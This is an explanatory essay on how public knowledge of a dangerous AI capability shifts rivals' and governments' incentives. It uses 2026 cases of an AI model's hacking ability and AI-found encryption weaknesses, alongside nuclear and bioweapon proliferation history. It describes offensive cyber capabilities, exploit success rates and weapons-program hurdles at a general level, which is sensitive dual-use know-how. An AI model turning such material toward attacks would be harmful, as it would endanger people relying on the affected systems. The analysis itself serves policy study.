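# How strategic incentives change once a dangerous AI capability is known to exist

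## What it means for a capability to be known, and two cases from 2026

A dangerous AI capability is something an AI system can do in testing, such as breaking into computer networks or reading encrypted messages, that could cause serious harm if the wrong people used it. When outsiders learn that such a capability exists, their incentives change, even if the developer never gives them access to the system. A rival laboratory has a new reason to think the same research would work for it too. Governments may want to restrict the research or obtain the capability for themselves, and people who run vulnerable systems have reason to fix them sooner than planned. Physicists, codebreakers and virologists faced versions of this problem long before capable AI systems existed.

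Two cases from 2026 illustrate what it means for an AI capability to be known. In April, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations. In December, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but did not publish the details.

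### Having, deploying and disclosing

A developer has a capability if its system can do the task being tested, whether or not the developer lets anyone use it. Deployment means making the system available for use, inside or outside the organisation. Disclosure means telling others what the system can do. These are easy to confuse because an ordinary product launch combines all three, but they can occur separately. Anthropic publicly disclosed Mythos Preview's hacking ability but deployed the model to only about fifty organisations. Two months later, it deployed a model of the same class to everyone, with the hacking ability blocked.

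A model can have a capability before its developer knows about it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. The skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the company learned of it by testing.

Disclosure comes in degrees, and it helps to have names for them. From least to most public:

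1. Known only to the developer. Staff have tested the system and seen the result, and outsiders have only their general expectations to go on.
2. Shared with a government. Officials, and often a few chosen partners, learn of the capability in confidence. They can act on it, and others may notice them acting.
3. Rumoured. Outsiders suspect something, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed it, and the rumour may well be wrong about what the thing is.
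4. Publicly asserted without the method. Somebody in a position to know states openly that the capability exists. Everyone else has to decide how far to believe it.
5. Demonstrated. Outsiders can check, because an independent tester has run the system or because its products are open to inspection. The method may still be secret.
6. Fully published. Anyone with the skill and the computing power can repeat the work.

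An existence proof is evidence that something can be done, without revealing how. It is weak when a capability has only been asserted and strong once someone has demonstrated it. These stages are ordered by how much the public knows, which need not match the order of events. A capability can skip a stage, and it can be at different stages for different audiences on the same day. The stage also depends on the exact claim. The claim that an AI model can find serious flaws in every major web browser may be well demonstrated while only the developer and the people repairing the flaws know what they are.

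### Common knowledge

Everyone can know that a capability exists without knowing that the others know. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The levels beyond the first determine whether people can act together.

Suppose a bank and a browser maker are each deciding whether to switch to a new encryption method that works only if both ends support it. With invented numbers, each firm gains 3 if both switch, loses 1 if it switches alone, and gets 0 if it stays put. A firm that puts probability q on the other switching expects 3q − (1 − q) from switching, which is above zero only if q is greater than 1/4. Suppose also that a government privately and separately briefs both firms that the old method is weak, and each thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the other has been briefed. A firm without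 a briefing has no reason to switch, so q is at most 1/5 and both firms stay put, although both know about the danger. A public warning would remove the doubt about whether the other firm knows. This would make a joint switch reasonable but not guaranteed, since each firm might still expect the other to delay.

Once a capability is public, governments can also no longer pretend they don't know about it. A government that learns of a foreign capability from its spies can keep the news secret while it decides what to do. After a public announcement, its allies, voters and rivals know that it knows, and they can see that doing nothing is a choice.

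However, when a company announces a capability, only the announcement becomes common knowledge. Whether the capability is real remains a matter of belief until somebody can check it, and two governments may read the same press release and reach quite different estimates.

### Bostrom's hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), is the source of the standard vocabulary for the harm that knowledge can do. It defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards by the form in which the information travels, and four of the forms matter here.

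A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He added that merely showing such a thing is possible can raise the chance that someone else will try to copy it and succeed. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known. For example, defenders who talk constantly about viral attacks may point an adversary towards viruses and away from less promising weapons. A signalling hazard arises when an action reveals a hidden quality of the person who takes it. In Bostrom's example, able researchers may avoid an important subject that attracts cranks because working on it would make them look unserious, so the subject goes unstudied.

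Publishing the full details of an attack on a computer system creates a data hazard. Saying only that the attack exists creates at most an idea hazard, plus an attention hazard if specialists already suspected the weakness. Silence can also be risky. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it.

His paper catalogues these harms, but he said he was not trying to estimate how common or serious they are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. An announcement that carries an idea hazard was therefore not necessarily a mistake.

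### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first learned of Mythos by accident. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that on 26 March 2026 two security researchers found a draft blog post in a publicly searchable store of Anthropic's unpublished files. Anthropic had written in the draft that the model was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. A spokesperson confirmed the same day that the model existed, that it brought advances in cybersecurity among other things, and that early-access customers were already testing it. In about an evening, the capability went from being known to the developer and some customers to being publicly asserted, with hardly any time as a rumour.

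The planned disclosure followed on 7 April, when Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. Under Project Glasswing, eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than forty other organisations that maintain critical software would use the model to find and repair flaws. Anthropic also mentioned continuing discussions with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive uses, but did not say when they began.

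Outsiders had a fair amount of evidence about what the model could do. Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The team also ran the models on roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded each crash on a five-step scale of severity. Mythos Preview reached the top grade, complete control of the target, on ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 had reached the third grade once. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning.

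These were still the developer's own figures, and more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been repaired, so the team could not responsibly describe them. It published cryptographic hashes of its reports instead. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document. In practice nobody can reconstruct a long report from its hash, but once the report is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the team had that exact text on the earlier date. The team promised to publish each document within 135 days after reporting the flaw. On 7 April, the few repaired and published flaws already served as a demonstration, but the hidden ones were still assertions that the team had promised to prove later.

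Within about a week, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, independently tested the model and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial control equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month after the original announcement, a newer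 version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten.

Britain was the only country besides the United States with access to the model in April, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Other governments knew the capability existed and could read the British results, but could not test it themselves. Anthropic was also investigating a claim that unauthorised users had accessed a version of the model, according to the same report.

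General release came on 9 June, less than three months after Anthropic had judged existing safeguards inadequate, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone. Separate AI systems screened its traffic and passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as they did with suspected distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic put the share of sessions affected at under 5%. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. (Anthropic suspended both soon afterwards, following a US government directive, and later restored them.)

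Deployment changed greatly in June, but public knowledge of the dangerous capability changed little. The British tests had already established that the capability was real, and using Fable 5 does not teach a customer how to train a similar model. Mythos-class hacking, as a general capability, has remained demonstrated but not fully published.

### The encryption findings

The second case is harder to follow because it involves several findings that people kept confusing with one another. Public-key systems such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography let strangers on the internet agree on a secret key and prove who they are. Symmetric ciphers, mainly the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), then scramble the traffic with that key. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody is publicly known to have built one, but the US National Institute of Standards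 and Technology (NIST) has prepared by standardising post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics chosen to resist such machines. Two of its standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

| Finding | What it concerns | Practical effect | Rung in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, 28 July | A lattice-based signature scheme, still a candidate and not in use | Halves the effective key size | Fully published |
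| Attack on 7-round AES, 28 July | A deliberately weakened version of AES-128 | None on the full 10-round cipher | Fully published |
| Lattice papers, 30 November | The mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, attacked with a quantum computer | None at key sizes in real use | Fully published |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, asserted jointly on 5 December | Some of the encryption now protecting the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards | No immediate threat, according to the companies | Publicly asserted without the method |

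Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the July results, which came from Mythos Preview. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, the model found an unexploited symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses. This cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of the scheme from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. The AES result made the best previous attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster, but an attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, far more than is possible.

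Both papers gave the full method, but outsiders can check the HAWK attack more easily because it comes with code that runs from start to finish. Nobody can run the AES attack, so a sceptic has to work through the argument. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in what the model had produced in a week.

Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June and given the US government advance copies. It ended its account by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that did have immediate real-world consequences.

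Something closer to that situation arose within months, though the dates are unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic said in their statement of 5 December only that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" and had promptly told the US government, and they deliberately withheld the exact timelines. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) dates the private conversations between the companies and the administration from the summer. Some of those early talks may have concerned the July results, which officials also saw in advance, so the summer date does not establish when anyone found the undisclosed weaknesses. The weaknesses were shared with the government but hidden from the public until late November.

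*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives a timeline of the rumours that followed. It begins on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the laboratories were holding back startling results in cryptography. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said Anthropic had briefed him on a paper, posted a hash of its title. Unlike Carlini's team, he had hashed a short phrase without adding random text to protect it, and somebody had recovered the title by the next morning.

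Anthropic released that paper and three others on the evening of 30 November. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real sizes it is much slower than existing methods. Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which both standards rely on, and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than twenty cryptographers who had assembled that weekend, advised everyone to keep moving to post-quantum methods. Some critics concluded that the secrecy had caused a panic over nothing. Thezvi observed that they had assumed this harmless paper was the whole story.

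On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The companies had already given private warnings, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). The NSA told agencies with national security systems to upgrade, and to isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix at once. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explained that part of the NSA's concern was that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. In a second statement, issued jointly with two other government bodies, the NSA said the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat".

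The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning* reported that some cryptographers inferred there was probably something else, because Anthropic's published result was harmless in practice and yet the NSA was alarmed. That night a group of large technology companies urged everyone to migrate as soon as possible, and Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, came close to confirming the inference: "Yes, we were briefed on something." When a user asked what was vulnerable, he answered that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Over the next two days Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, went further and said there had been a new and valid discovery, in remarks to the Financial Times summarised in HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic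 to pause AI cryptography research*. The discovery was different from the one Anthropic had published.

On 5 December the developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, made their own public assertion. They wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, that they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that they had nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies would not publish their methods, but they said they were bringing the migration of their own systems forward by years, to the first half of 2027, which would be an expensive step to take over an empty claim. These exclusions suggest that the trouble lies in the older public-key systems, as Prince had hinted, but neither company has named an algorithm.

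On 6 December VandeHei reported that Google, to a lesser extent, had told the government of similar progress. By this account the companies believed they plausibly could crack encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. That is compatible with the joint statement, since a weakness can greatly reduce the computing power an attack needs and still leave the attack needing a great deal. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, likewise wrote that RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, remained unbroken. So the undisclosed weaknesses have been publicly asserted, and a British official has vouched for them, but outsiders have no public demonstration to examine. The latest report, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026), appeared in the first hours of 7 December UTC and covers the pause that the NSA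 had requested and the tighter restrictions it was considering.

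## What rivals learn from the fact that something works

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told every other laboratory that AI models could find weaknesses in encryption that people use, but said almost nothing about how. A laboratory that believes them knows that a method exists. Whether it starts looking for one depends on what had been holding it back, and a simple model of the decision helps separate the possible reasons.

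### The decision to try

Suppose a rival is considering a research project that costs C and has a probability p of yielding a prize worth V. For a rival that is neutral about risk, the project is worth starting if p × V is greater than C. If the prize is worth $50 million, the project costs $10 million and the probability of success is 0.1, the expected return is only $5 million, so the rival stays out. It would need a probability above 0.2 to go ahead.

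That 0.1 is the product of two probabilities the rival has estimated, p = f × s. Here f is the probability that anyone can build the capability with present technology, and s is the probability that the rival can build it if anyone can. If f is 0.25 and s is 0.4, p is 0.1. An existence proof that the rival fully believes raises f to 1 and leaves s unchanged. Then p is 0.4, the expected return is 20, and the rival invests, though it has learned nothing about the method and neither the prize nor the cost has changed.

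A weaker rival might also start with a p of 0.1 if it was already 80% sure that the capability was possible but gave itself only a one-in-eight chance of achieving it if so. The existence proof raises its p to 0.125, for an expected return of 6.25, and it still stays out. In general, an existence proof multiplies p by 1/f, and it changes the decision only if C lies between f × s × V and s × V. It therefore has the most effect on rivals that are able but sceptical, and little effect on those that lack the skill or that never doubted the capability was possible and are already working on it.

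A rival does not need to be certain that the capability is real. The sceptical rival in the example needs p to reach 0.2, which requires f to rise from 0.25 to 0.5. That takes evidence three times as likely to appear if the capability is real as if it is not. A boast from a company with something to sell may be weaker than that. The British government's tests of Mythos Preview were probably strong enough, since outsiders ran them and the results included the model's failures.

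News of a capability can also change C and V. When Anthropic reported how little time and money the attack on HAWK had taken, it gave rivals an estimate of C as well as a reason to raise f. V can fall or rise. A company may find second place worth less than first, while a government may want a capability more once an adversary has it.

### Looking for the method

The example assumed a value for s, but it can be derived from a search. Suppose there are 25 possible approaches, exactly one of which works if any does, and the rival has no reason to prefer one to another. Each costs 1 to try, so a budget of 10 covers ten of them at once. If the capability is possible, the chance that the working approach is among those ten is 10/25, which is the 0.4 used above.

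Knowing that the capability exists does not help a rival choose among the 25 approaches, but a hint that rules some of them out does. If the rival can afford ten attempts, ruling out five approaches raises its chance of success to 10/20, and ruling out fifteen makes success certain. A rival that tries approaches one at a time until it succeeds will need (n + 1)/2 attempts on average, which is 13 with 25 candidates, 5.5 with ten and 3 with five.

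An existence proof also changes what a failure means. Take the sceptical rival before the news, with f at 0.25, and suppose it has somehow tried ten approaches without success. Its confidence that the thing is possible has dropped to about 17%, and the chance that the next attempt works is about 1.1%. With a prize of 50, that attempt is worth roughly 0.56 and costs 1, so the rival should give up. For a rival that knows the thing works, each failure makes the next attempt more attractive, because fewer candidates remain. After the same ten failures it has fifteen left, so the next has a one-in-fifteen chance of working, and trying it is worth about 3.3.

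Real announcements nearly always include hints. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, so rivals learned that they did not need a special programme of hacker training. OpenAI and Anthropic said in their joint statement that the encryption weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, which rules out ordinary software bugs. They also said the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematical principles that do not share the weaknesses. Those two details would considerably narrow the search for anyone trying to find them.

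This model's least realistic assumption is that all approaches are equally likely to work. Experienced researchers start by ranking the approaches, and a good ranking can shorten the search as much as several hints would. Two rivals that hear the same announcement may therefore have searches of very different lengths.

### Farm Hall and Moscow, August 1945

In August 1945 Britain was holding ten German physicists at Farm Hall, an English manor house, and secretly recording their conversations. They included Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg, the most influential scientist in Germany's wartime nuclear programme. The transcript extracts in Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics*, printed with a physicist's commentary, show an expert's estimate of feasibility changing over a single evening.

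When Hahn told the group about Hiroshima at dinner on 6 August, Heisenberg did not believe it and suggested that some dilettante in America had bluffed the authorities. The BBC's nine o'clock broadcast convinced them the news was genuine, and later that night Heisenberg tried to work out for Hahn how much uranium such a bomb would need. He reasoned that each fission releases two neutrons, so about 80 doublings would split the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235. He assumed a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions, in a random direction each time. Eighty such steps would take it about √80 × 6, or 54, centimetres from its starting point, so he estimated that the bomb would need a ball of uranium of that radius, weighing about a ton.

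Bernstein and Cassidy point out that a ball of that size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could have lifted. Heisenberg's method was also wrong, because it left out the neutrons that escape through the surface. A chain reaction grows only if neutrons cause new fissions faster than they escape. He thought about the problem over the following week, and on 14 August he gave his colleagues the outlines of a proper calculation.

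He could have done the physics years earlier. He told Hahn that he had never worked out the quantity because he never believed anyone could get pure uranium-235. This fits the model closely. Because his f was low, one of the world's best physicists had not spent even a week on the question, and he had an answer eight days after the existence proof.

Heisenberg knew more than that the bomb existed, however. He knew the size of the explosion, the prisoners were reading the newspapers eagerly, and a bomb dropped from an aircraft could not weigh 13 tons. Another possible explanation for the earlier neglect is that the physicists found the goal unattractive. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague, claimed that evening that they had not wanted to succeed, on principle. Bernstein and Cassidy reject this, since von Weizsäcker had himself offered the German army's weapons bureau an idea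 for a nuclear explosive in 1940. They find that the group had persuaded itself a wartime bomb was unfeasible, partly for sound economic reasons. Cost certainly weighed on the physicists. Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 men. A week's thought at Farm Hall also produced only a calculation, and the Germans had barely begun on the harder problems, such as separating the uranium.

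Two weeks after Hiroshima, on 20 August, Stalin signed a decree setting up a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria (Soviet State Defense Committee, 1945). The committee would direct everything from uranium prospecting, at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, to the production of a bomb. It had ten days to name the institutes and enterprises it wanted to take over. A new directorate with its own line in the budget would run the laboratories and factories, and nobody could interfere in its work or demand information about it without special permission. The decree also put Beria in charge of foreign intelligence on atomic bombs and the uranium industry.

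The decree is unusually good evidence that a demonstration can redirect a state's resources, because it is dated, names the people responsible and gives them money. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of learning that a bomb is possible. Soviet intelligence had known of Western bomb research since September 1941, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, and in June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow a sketch and a detailed description of the design. Hiroshima removed whatever doubt remained about whether the design worked. It also showed every government what the weapon could do to a city and to a war, which raised V. We cannot tell from the decree how much of the Soviet response came from the removal of doubt and how much from the increase in V.

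### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials later ran something closer to a controlled trial. By the early 1960s four countries had nuclear weapons, and analysts called the possibility that an unknown number of others might follow the "Nth country problem". In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two new physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only public information. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has released most of what is known about the project.

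The rules required a "militarily significant" explosive yield, meaning that a few such bombs would change a small nation's foreign relations. The participants could read open literature and use the laboratory's computers for unclassified work, but had to avoid secret material. A committee of insiders supervised them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the right track. In terms of the search model, the laboratory was trying to keep hints from them.

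The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took nearly three. Robert Selden joined in March 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966. The team could have finished much sooner with the simple gun-type design used at Hiroshima, in which one piece of uranium is fired into another. They chose plutonium implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two official critics remarked that a real Nth country might have cared more about quick results. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966 and ran a hypothetical test of the bomb in April 1967. They learned only after their final briefing at Livermore that it would have worked, with an explosion of the same order as Hiroshima's. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

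In their report, the physicists compared themselves with the scientists who had built the first bomb at Los Alamos. The wartime team had more people, more experience and some of the best physicists alive, but the Livermore team had "the advantages of knowing that a bomb could be built" and two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. We can't tell how much each of these two advantages helped, because Livermore did not run a second team that had the literature but believed a bomb was impossible. James Frank, who edited the report, also doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

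They also produced only a design. *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) points out that a paper design is a long way from making the nuclear material, casting the explosives and assembling the device without getting killed. The laboratory estimated that to make 50 kilograms of plutonium, a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, typically costing $60 million at the time, and then several hundred staff and about $10 million a year to run them. Three years of work by a couple of young physicists cost little by comparison. For a country that already knew a bomb was possible, most of C came from the plutonium.

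The laboratory kept the details of the design secret but did not classify the fact that the participants had succeeded using only open sources. That fact alone shows that public information is enough to design a bomb.

### A warning that al-Qaeda took up

Germ weapons, unlike the atomic bomb in 1945, were already old when al-Qaeda became interested in them. Its interest is a good example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. One file was a message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. Zawahiri had been reading a book on biological and chemical weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes him as saying that al-Qaeda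 had noticed such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern about how easily people could make them from ordinary materials.

Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead dated al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. The memo deserves more weight, since Zawahiri was explaining his own thinking to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the detail, but both accounts could be true of different people in the organisation.

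In the model, the warnings changed al-Qaeda's estimates of s and C. Officials kept saying that these weapons were easy to make, which was wrong, at least for a group like this one. Al-Qaeda began its programme in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the shortage of money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, who had a bachelor's degree, was still at work in Kandahar when the American-led invasion forced the group to abandon the laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and legal protection as a religious body, but it had also failed with anthrax, spraying a harmless vaccine strain from the top of a Tokyo building in 1993.

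So the warnings seem to have turned al-Qaeda's attention to biological weapons without giving it the ability to make them. Zawahiri understood part of the difficulty, and in the same message he told Atif that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach.

### Skill that does not travel

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people cannot fully write down. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports their definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as information that someone can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and send by impersonal means. They argue that if every experienced designer died without training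 a successor, the world would have to reinvent the bomb almost from the beginning.

Their main evidence is that copying took so long. Soviet designers had Fuchs's description of the American plutonium bomb, some of Europe's best physicists and Stalin's full support, but they took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, Britain's attempt to copy it also took longer than the wartime project and produced a noticeably different design. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it wanted but still had to learn to operate it. By its defeat in 1991, it had not solved the problems of making nuclear material or designing a weapon.

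The physicists at Los Alamos had also underestimated the engineering problems involved in building the bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the material was available. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on those engineering problems.

This is a strong objection to any view in which a leaked secret is enough to produce a bomb, but a weaker one to the investment model. In that model, an existence proof does not raise s, and tacit knowledge explains well why s stays low and C stays high after the news is out. The four years the Soviet Union took are also hard to interpret. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that making plutonium in a country wrecked by war took a massive effort, which would have been necessary however skilled the designers were. Dennis's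 *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a state needs, from uranium or plutonium to an institution able to manage a huge construction project, and most of the items have little to do with craft. MacKenzie and Spinardi also allow that someone willing to take short cuts could assemble a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the war ended. That was slower than the original project but faster than Americans had expected. Around the end of the war, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American project, predicted 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never manage it (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*). People who hold a capability know how hard it was to get, and these forecasters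 gave too little weight to how much easier a second attempt might be for a country that knew a bomb was possible and had a stolen description to follow.

### How quickly AI rivals have caught up

The gaps between AI developers are far shorter. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the AI Security Institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April. GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos on some of the institute's shorter hacking puzzles, and the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

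Two weeks later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in three of ten attempts at the same simulation, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six of ten. With so few attempts, that difference is weak evidence that Mythos was ahead. If the two models were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, Mythos would still lead by at least three successes nearly one time in five by chance.

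Twenty-three days is not enough time to copy a frontier model, which takes months to train and test. Even counting from the leak of 26 March, OpenAI had only five weeks. It must have already developed nearly all of GPT-5.5's ability, or been close to doing so, before it learned anything about Mythos. The announcement might have affected how OpenAI tested the model or presented the results, but it can hardly explain the model's ability.

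In an older case, one company's release could more plausibly have influenced a rival's work. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users and did not publish its training method. But it said that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by getting rewards for good answers, and that results improved with more of this training and with more time to think. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, which came close to o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained how it had trained the model.

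In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published a paper on training models to do mathematics that introduced the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI then supplied an existence proof and a useful hint, and the four months between o1 and R1 were long enough for DeepSeek to react. OpenAI's news may have persuaded DeepSeek to put more computing power behind an approach it already had, but nobody outside the company can say how much later R1 would have arrived without that news.

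The gap was shorter still in factoring, in September 2026. The security of RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors, and researchers measure progress on a public list of challenge numbers. PrimePages' entry on the larger factor of RSA-260, *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), records that Eric Lu factored that challenge number on 3 September, beating a record that had stood since February 2020. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896. As Cook explains in *New RSA number factored*, some of the names count decimal digits and others count bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits, so RSA-896 is the larger number. By the usual formula for the best known method, it takes about two and a half times as much work to factor.

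Lu set the first new record in six and a half years, and Weis set another within 16 days. The timing suggests the effect of an existence proof, although everyone in the field already knew that factoring an 862-bit number was possible, so f had been close to 1 all along. If people learned anything from Lu's result that affected their decisions, it was that one person could now attempt, with spare equipment, a project that once needed a specialist team. "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reported that both men had used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics chips, and had run it on idle machines. Coding agents could also explain the timing even if Lu's result had no influence on Weis, since agents that were good enough for Lu were good enough for Weis in the same month. A computation of this size takes a while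 to prepare and run, so Weis may well have begun before Lu finished.

The gap between countries is longer. In December 2026, the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are some months behind the strongest models that American companies have released. They are further behind the best models American laboratories have, because the laboratories keep some stronger models unreleased, and the encryption weaknesses came from unreleased models. The lag behind released models is also a poor measure of what Chinese developers learn from announcements, because they can also learn by studying published research, using American products, and in some cases training on those products' outputs (distillation). None of these methods depends on news that a secret capability exists.

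### Would they have arrived anyway?

All of these intervals measure how long a rival took after the news, but the effect of the news is the difference between that and how long the rival would have taken without it. If a laboratory matches a capability in four months, the disclosure saved it two months if it would otherwise have needed six, and nothing if it would have needed four anyway. A short gap often means that the rival was already close behind, not that the news helped it much, since a rival that is four months behind cannot gain more than four months from an announcement.

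The AI Security Institute's data give some idea of how close the leading developers were. The institute estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Data from METR, a research non-profit that makes similar estimates for software engineering, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

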